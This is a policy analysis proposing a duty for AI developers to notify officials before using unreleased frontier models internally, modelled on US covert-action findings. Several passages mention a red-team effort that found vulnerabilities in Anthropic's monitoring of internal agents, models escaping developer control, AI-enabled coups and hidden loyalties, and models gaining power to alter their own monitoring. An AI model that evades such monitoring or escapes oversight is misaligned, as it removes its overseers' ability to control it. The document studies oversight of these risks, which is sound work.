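In July 2026, OpenAI publicly described how it had paused internal use of a long-running model and later restored it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires a developer to tell the state about either step. If OpenAI reassessed the catastrophic risk before restoring the model, California should get a summary, but that summary is exempt from the state's public records law. The public account was therefore voluntary. In such accounts, California law prohibits materially false or misleading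 statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. That prohibition covers omissions only if they make the account misleading.

### Does European law reach purely internal use?

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put AI systems or models on the European market. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is a product or tool built around it. The Act also covers systems that a company puts "into service", which includes supplying them for its own use. For general-purpose models, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market, which a company that keeps its model to itself does not seem to do.

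Kwon and Casper address this problem using recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model normally has to be built into a system with tools and connections to be useful, so they conclude that the Act would cover most internal models.

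The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts an internal coding assistant. But if the assistant helps train the company's next commercial model, it is arguably essential to a product. That argument seems right for AI research but weaker for, say, a model that reviews the company's contracts.

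Two exceptions in Article 2 add to the dispute. One exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it protects work such as experiments on how models behave, but should not cover speeding up commercial development. The other exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. They argue that this exemption ends once staff start relying on the system for real work. Pistillo sets out the arguments on both sides and calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Both readings are plausible, and a company has a reason to choose the narrower reading of the Act.

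Even if the Act applies, regulators may learn little about a model used only internally. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release it. They also give regulators a general description of their safety procedures. But they have to submit a detailed report on the model's abilities, test results and use in developing other models only when they place it on the market. If the Act applies, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that maximum is far more than any state penalty.

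### What the reports leave out

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the rules they compare, the first of which is unclear scope. California and New York require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". This matters less than they suggest, because the duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. The greater weakness is that the duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a developer that rarely assesses its models, as its own framework may allow, will have little to summarize.

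Timing is another gap, because internal systems have no release dates and engineers may retrain them or connect them to new tools every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and changes through small steps in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, although the company considered none of the steps important enough to disclose. Intelligence officials face a similar temptation to decide that a change to a covert action is not "significant". But their statute at least lists factors for the President to consider, while the state laws leave the criteria to the developer.

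The third gap is that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, so they can't check what they are told. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see the monitoring data. They cite a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as a worse design. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department could penalize noncompliance only by blocking release, which wouldn't deter a company that doesn't want to release the model. The department would also have to know which companies to ask.

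Illinois's audits should help with verification, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits, so an auditor may mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. Bills in New York would go further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in May, would have the new office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. Another bill would add outside verifiers.

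The law doesn't oblige anyone to act on a summary once it arrives. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries on internal use. The law also doesn't give the office the power to demand the full assessment or stop a company from using a model. The state may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies.

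Legislators will mostly receive information about incidents, without the companies' names. Starting in January 2028, New York will send its annual report to the Governor and eight legislators, the state's equivalent of the Gang of Eight.

California also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The CIA managers who questioned Operation CHAOS in 1971 had no such channel for reporting. California legislators removed contractors from this protection, and other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law, while Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois law includes some protection.

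The definition of catastrophic risk creates another problem that better reports would not solve. An executive who used an undisclosed system to manipulate an election or ruin a competitor might not kill anyone or destroy any property. The model would not be evading its developer's control, because it would be doing what the executive asked. California's law says that a fall in share value does not count as damage. The duty to report therefore largely excludes the danger of insiders gaining power, one of the two main scenarios in the work of Stix and colleagues.

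The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If an intelligence agency used a company's unreleased model in a lawful covert action, the risks of that operation would not count as catastrophic, however large they were. The company might still have to publish a report on the model, because the agency is presumably a third party, but could redact details to protect national security. No part of the law applies where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract.

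### What companies disclose by choice

Charnock and colleagues set out what a useful disclosure would contain. They think the usual definition of internal deployment is too narrow, because a model that customers can also buy may still do sensitive work inside the company. They would cover any model that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Among other things, they want developers to disclose:

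- how much of their internal computing goes to these models;
- how long the models work without human direction;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- who can use the models, and for what purposes the company prohibits using them.

Some of these answers would help competitors, who could learn that a company had trained a new model or found a new use for one. News that a rival was shifting its computing power to internal research might also push others to do the same. The paper proposes that companies publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. This would protect most trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on the judgment of whoever saw the details, as it does with the intelligence committees.

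Outsiders have already found problems this way. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have found them by reading a quarterly summary, so the exercise is better evidence for giving outsiders access than for requiring more reports. But it was one exercise on part of one company's defenses, and Anthropic had agreed to it.

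Proposals for embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies also rely on voluntary participation, as does the accord that companies reached with the White House in September 2026, so a company that stops admitting evaluators breaks a promise but not necessarily a law.

The state laws could give such promises some force. In California and New York, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, which must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a company's framework promised outside evaluators permanent access to its internal systems, the Attorney General could penalize it for denying them that access. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

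## Could a duty modelled on findings govern secret internal use of AI?

The covert action rules normally apply before an operation begins, unlike the state laws' periodic summaries. A company under a similar duty would have to sign a determination and send it to officials before its staff began relying on a model unknown to outsiders.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly that duty, though several authors have proposed parts of it.

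### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal is in a short article by Deeks (2023), a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* suggests that Congress copy the covert action statute for the government's own high-risk AI. The President would sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used, for example, a system that could start an armed conflict by itself. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that the use was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. Congressional committees would be told soon after the President signed. If requiring the President's signature proved too burdensome, cabinet officers could sign instead. The proposed statute would not cover a company using its own model.

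The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) goes further, proposing that Congress designate high-risk areas of government where the executive branch could not deploy AI without Congress's approval. Findings, by contrast, do not need the intelligence committees' approval. This proposal also applies only to the government.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI, whether in a company or a government, could use it to seize power. They want rules against such use, audits for hidden loyalties in models, and wider sharing of the best systems. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely. A notice duty could serve that aim, but they do not model their proposals on findings.

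The pieces that do concern companies come from several places:

- Stix and colleagues want a company to give selected government agencies a "system card", which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, before it uses the model internally.
- America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, from a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants companies to disclose any model at least as capable as the best they already have, whatever stage of development it has reached.
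- ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes confidential federal disclosure of how far a company has automated its research. The government could go to court to halt internal use.
- Anthropic has proposed that each company name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and confirm before deploying a model that it has put the framework into practice.

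The table lists these pieces in the order of the covert action statute. The combined duty is hypothetical, and the last column shows which pieces others have proposed and which are new in this report.

| Covert action rule | Counterpart for a company | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The President signs | The chief executive signs a determination that internal use serves a stated purpose and is worth the risk | Deeks, for agencies; Anthropic proposes a named officer |
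| Writing comes before the act | The company completes the document before anyone relies on the model for real work | Stix and colleagues |
| The finding names participants | The company lists the teams, contractors and agencies with access, and the AI systems the model can direct | Charnock and colleagues, for staff; otherwise new |
| Notice comes first | Officials receive the determination before use begins | Stix and colleagues |
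| The President may restrict notice, with reasons he must renew | The company may limit notice to a few cleared officials and must renew its reasons every 30 days | New |
| Significant changes need fresh notice | The company reports new powers or looser supervision before they take effect | Adapted from Charnock and colleagues |
| One purpose is off limits | The company may not secretly use the model to deceive voters or officials | Deeks, for agencies; new for companies |
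| No finding, no money | No computing power goes to the model without a signed determination | New |

### What breaks in the move

A chief executive's signature would carry less accountability than a President's. A President answers to voters and Congress can impeach him, while a chief executive answers to a board that he may control. His signature would still matter to subordinates. An engineer could refuse to connect the model to the company's systems without the signed document, much as the CIA's deputy director refused to go on with the Iranian arms shipments in 1985 without a finding. Stix and colleagues suggest an internal board to oversee decisions about internal use. If its members had to countersign, the chief executive would have to persuade them first.

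A duty to write a finding before an act works only if the act has an identifiable start. A covert action has a first payment or a first delivery, but Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. Companies can identify such a moment when they want to. Anthropic, for example, set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before it allowed wide internal use. A law could set the starting point as the first time a model does what Charnock and colleagues call a privileged task, such as AI research.

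A finding only has to name agencies, but a company's list would have to include software, because internal models can call other AI systems and a company can make variants of one model for different teams. A list of names would soon be out of date. A record of what each model may do, such as change code or start training runs, would probably stay accurate for longer.

Existing American schemes for prior notice count back from a model's release. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they plan to release a model to other partners. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, that would require access for the NSA at least 21 days before a model enters commerce. If a company never plans to release a model, there is no date to count from.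 The America First Policy Institute's trigger avoids this problem because it depends on what the model can do.

The rule on restricted notice would need a shorter time limit than the President's 180 days. According to the institute, undisclosed models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones, so a company would probably have released or replaced a model well before 180 days ran out. The table therefore uses 30 days. The reason for secrecy would also have to change. A President must cite "vital interests of the United States", but a company would always regard its commercial secrets as vital. A better reason would be that the notice describes how to defeat a safeguard.

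Charnock and colleagues propose a new report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They discuss counting a change as significant if it invalidates the company's "safety case", its argument that the model is safe enough to use. This test is more precise than the state laws, but the company writes the safety case. They also concede that frequent triggers might lead companies to report hastily or badly. A short list of significant changes in the statute would leave less room for judgement. It could include letting a model start training runs without approval, letting it alter its own monitoring, or ending human review of its work.

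For government AI, Deeks would extend the ban on influencing American politics to uses with "a high likelihood" of influencing public opinion, even if nobody intended it. That would close the gap that let CIA officers produce material they foresaw Americans would read, as long as Americans were not the target. Her ban would not work for a company, which may lawfully lobby and advertise. A narrower one could prohibit impersonating voters, hiding from officials that they are dealing with a machine, and building a hidden loyalty into a model. It would cover some of the conduct that Davidson and his co-authors fear and that the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk largely misses.

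Computing power is a private company's closest equivalent to public money, though not an exact one, because a large model cannot run without it and somebody has to allocate it. Stix and colleagues propose an incentive rather than a prohibition. The government could provide access to energy and better security in return for transparency, but a company that already has enough energy and security could decline.

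### What officials know on day 30

Suppose a large developer sends California its regular summary on 1 March 2027 (day 0) while it is still training a new model that it does not plan to sell. Its next summary is due on 1 June. The table compares that schedule with the hypothetical duty.

| Date | What happens | Officials learn from the quarterly summary | Officials learn from prior notice |
|---|---|---|---|
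| 8 March (day 7) | The chief executive signs a determination, if the law requires one | Nothing | The model exists, what it did in tests, who will use it and for what |
| 11 March (day 10) | Researchers start using the model | Nothing | The starting date |
| 18 March (day 17) | The company lets the model start training runs without approval | Nothing | The new power, before it takes effect |
| 25 March (day 24) | Staff stop reviewing most of the model's changes to training code | Nothing | The looser supervision, before it takes effect |
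| 31 March (day 30) | The model has been at work for 20 days | Nothing | All of the above |
| 1 June (day 92) | The summary arrives | The company's account of the risk, if it assessed the risk | Nothing new from the summary |

On day 30, the officials who receive notice can ask why a model that has been in use for 20 days no longer needs anyone's approval to start a training run. The other officials do not know there is anything to ask about, unless an incident serious enough to report has occurred. If the two-month estimate still holds, customers could be using an equally capable model by about 11 May, three weeks before the summary arrives.

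Prior notice looks so much better partly because the example assumes an honest company and officials who read what they receive. The officials have only three days before the researchers start and cannot refuse, which would put them roughly in the position of the Gang of Eight. The later notices may be more useful, because by then the officials know which model to ask about and, if the statute copies the intelligence committees' right to request documents, can demand its test results.

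### Who can say no?

Congress can deny the CIA money, though only slowly. A regulator does not fund AI companies, but the federal government can put pressure on them in other ways, and in 2026 it did so much faster than Congress has ever cut off a covert action. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The department began to lift the controls two weeks later.

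Companies would find it hard to ignore questions from officials with that kind of power, but they would also have a strong reason to tell those officials as little as possible. In August a Senate letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), asked the administration what standards and legal authority it relied on to restrict models. A chief executive who doesn't know the answers may prefer to describe a new model as a minor update.

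Putting a judge between the notice and the penalty would reduce that fear. ARI's plan does this, as does a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on reporting by Politico, says the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction after its experience in June. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

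A court is the fairest substitute for control over funding, because a company can argue its case and roughly predict the result. But a threshold as high as Anthropic's would rarely cover the changes on days 17 and 24, so officials could usually only ask about them.

### Who should receive the notice?

The intelligence committees do not run covert operations, so they have no direct use for a secret radio transmitter. But some of the agencies that might receive notice of a new AI model would strongly want to have it.

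Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that the NSA had already used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software. The administration was also considering whether such models could give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies offensive cyber capabilities. The America First Policy Institute calls Mythos 5-level capabilities "must-haves" for national security agencies, and its list of recipients starts with the NSA. The Secure AI Act also names the NSA.

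There is a case for choosing the NSA, which can judge a model's hacking skills better than almost anyone and knows how to keep a secret. But exclusive access is as much a concern with officials as with executives. An agency that hopes to use a dangerous capability is a poor judge of whether a company should have it, and it may want to tell the public even less than the company does.

One option is for the company to send its notice simultaneously to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, and to the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. The center tests models and doesn't conduct operations, but it answers to a President who may want the model. Congress would be notified too so that the administration isn't the only part of government that knows. If an agency then asked the company for the model, that request could trigger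 the signed determination that Deeks proposes. Nobody has published this combination, although part of it has a precedent. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees about serious incidents that companies report to it.

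Congress would first have to agree on which committee should receive the notices. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Until this is settled, several committees could claim the notices, and each might receive only part of the information, as happened with American operations in Niger.

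State offices are another possible recipient. They have no hacking units, so they would not want the model for themselves. But they may lack staff who can handle classified information, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

### How would anyone discover a missing notice?

According to Kwon and Casper, officials can demand documents only from a company they know is covered, but they need those documents to know that it is covered. Registration, as in New York, identifies the company but not its models. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-known developer that has never released a model. The institute says the government has no visibility into the company.

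Staff are the most likely source of reports of a breach. Far more people use a new model inside a large company than know about a typical covert action, and any of them could notice that no determination exists. Employees need a simple rule to recognize a breach, and it is much easier for them to report that a model has no signed determination than that it poses a material catastrophic risk.

Auditors can find problems that employees miss or tolerate. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine the strongest models they use internally, so that it could assess internal risk across several companies for the first time. The companies gave this access voluntarily, and the evaluators still depended on each company to say which models were its most capable.

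An auditor could test that statement against computing records. Companies already measure how much computing power each job uses, because it is expensive. If the law required a determination number for every large internal workload, an auditor could search the logs for work without one. A company could evade the check by splitting a job into smaller pieces or running it on somebody else's machines, but it would then have to falsify records that its own accountants use.

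President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order imposed a simpler duty, requiring developers to notify the government when they trained very large models, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Congress gave the rules in Reagan's 1987 directive on findings more protection by putting them into a statute, which a president cannot rescind alone.

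### Can Congress demand this of a private company?

A duty modelled on findings would probably require an act of Congress. ML Strategies describes Executive Order 14409 as expressly disclaiming any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Haug Partners, a law firm, doubts that the President could compel companies to take part without new legislation.

Congress would in one respect have a stronger legal position with a company than with the President, because a company's chief executive has no constitutional power to keep secrets from Congress. A statute could therefore require notice "before use begins" rather than "timely" notice.

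Companies could also argue that a compulsory report is compelled speech under the First Amendment. The administration has raised this concern about state laws, in an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that compel disclosures which may violate the amendment. The review could reach California's law, according to JD Supra's *March 2026*. The objection is strongest against reports that a company must publish, especially if they make it express an opinion about its own dangers, and weaker against confidential reports of facts, such as a test score or the number of people with access.

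Trade secrets raise a separate problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses them. The Court also accepted that the government can require a company seeking a license to hand over data on known terms. That reasoning fits an AI developer less well, since a developer using a model internally isn't asking for permission to sell anything. A notice duty would therefore need strict limits on who may read the documents and what they may do with them. Those limits would also keep an agency from using a notice to learn about the model for its own purposes.

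### Which words would companies stretch?

The Pentagon describes much of its secret activity abroad as preparation for possible wars. The equivalent labels at an AI company would be "research", "testing" and "evaluation". Nearly every use of an unreleased model produces information about it, so a developer could say it was still testing a model that was writing half of the company's code.

Rules that name specific models become outdated just as easily. The June export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but by some reports a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and was not covered. The America First Policy Institute warns that companies could also avoid coverage by altering a model slightly or saying that they do not intend to release that version. It proposes covering any system that matches or beats the company's own best on a government benchmark. However, the benchmark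 under the executive order covers only hacking, and the government plans to keep it classified. Tech Policy Press objects that a developer or a member of Congress should at least be able to find out what kinds of ability make a model "covered".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to models "made available or used" in commerce. "Used" probably reaches internal models, but a company could argue that work inside its own offices isn't commerce. The dispute over traditional military activities is a reason to settle such points in the statute. Congress could provide that a model is in internal use once it has done privileged work for, say, 14 days, whatever the company calls that work.

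### Audits, evaluators, publicity and licenses

A notice duty competes with other ways of checking internal models.

| Measure | When outsiders learn of a model | Who checks the company's account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Before use | Nobody, unless the law adds inspections | Officials may receive a false or empty document |
| Periodic audit | At the next audit | An independent firm | The auditor may know only the models it is shown |
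| Embedded evaluators | As events happen | People inside the company | They depend on the company's cooperation and may grow close to it |
| Public reporting | When the company publishes | Journalists, researchers and rivals | Companies leave out whatever helps competitors or thieves |
| Licensing | Before use or release | The licensing agency | Delay, and great power for whoever grants the license |

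Audits have attracted the most support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists them among the FRONTIER Act's requirements. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, adds continuous testing, but its audits would take place before release, so a model used only internally might not be audited. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a similar plan by OpenAI does not state the prerequisites for its audits and comparable reports.

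Embedded evaluators would probably learn the most. They could see changes to a model's permissions the day they happened, without waiting for a lawyer to decide whether the changes were significant. They would also need the right to tell someone outside, or they would be in the same position as the members of Congress who objected to warrantless surveillance in sealed letters.

Licensing is the only measure in the table that includes the power to refuse permission. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes close, but it does not restrict a model the company never releases. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosures, judicial review and possibly an override by Congress. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized a White House plan that would effectively have required government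 approval before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. A notice requirement is closer to the bills that passed than licensing is.

Notice and audits would work better together. A file of determinations tells an auditor which models to look for, and a company that expects an audit has reason to keep the file complete. Without inspections, a duty to notify would provide information earlier than the state summaries do but would mostly share their weakness.

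### The case against any such duty

The cost of paperwork is the easiest objection to answer. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to fall at the start, when a company makes an inventory of its internal models, because developers already write up their tests. But they did not measure the cost, and a determination that puts the chief executive at personal legal risk would get far more legal review than a model card does.

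Those lawyers are also the main source of delay. Even if the duty had no waiting period, staff who want to try a new model may have to wait for counsel to review the wording, while a rival abroad would not. Haug Partners observes that the 30 days in Executive Order 14409 may be too long for a competitive market and too short for proper testing. A three-day notice takes much less time but allows no testing.

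Leaks are a more serious danger. A foreign spy who obtained the notices would learn which companies held the most capable models, who could use them and how closely anyone was watching. For covert action, the government limits leaks by telling fewer people, but that also reduces the chance that somebody will object. Short notices would help, if the technical details stayed at the company for inspectors to read there.

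The hardest objection is that notices could give false assurance. Officials may file away notices they can't evaluate, while the public may believe that someone is in charge. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any reporting standard as a ceiling, and that the prospect of disclosure can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. A company could also defend itself as the CIA did after its interrogation program became public, by pointing out that the people it briefed had not objected. Section 3093 doesn't rule out that defense, but a new statute could provide that receiving a notice does not amount to approval and that officials' silence is no defense.
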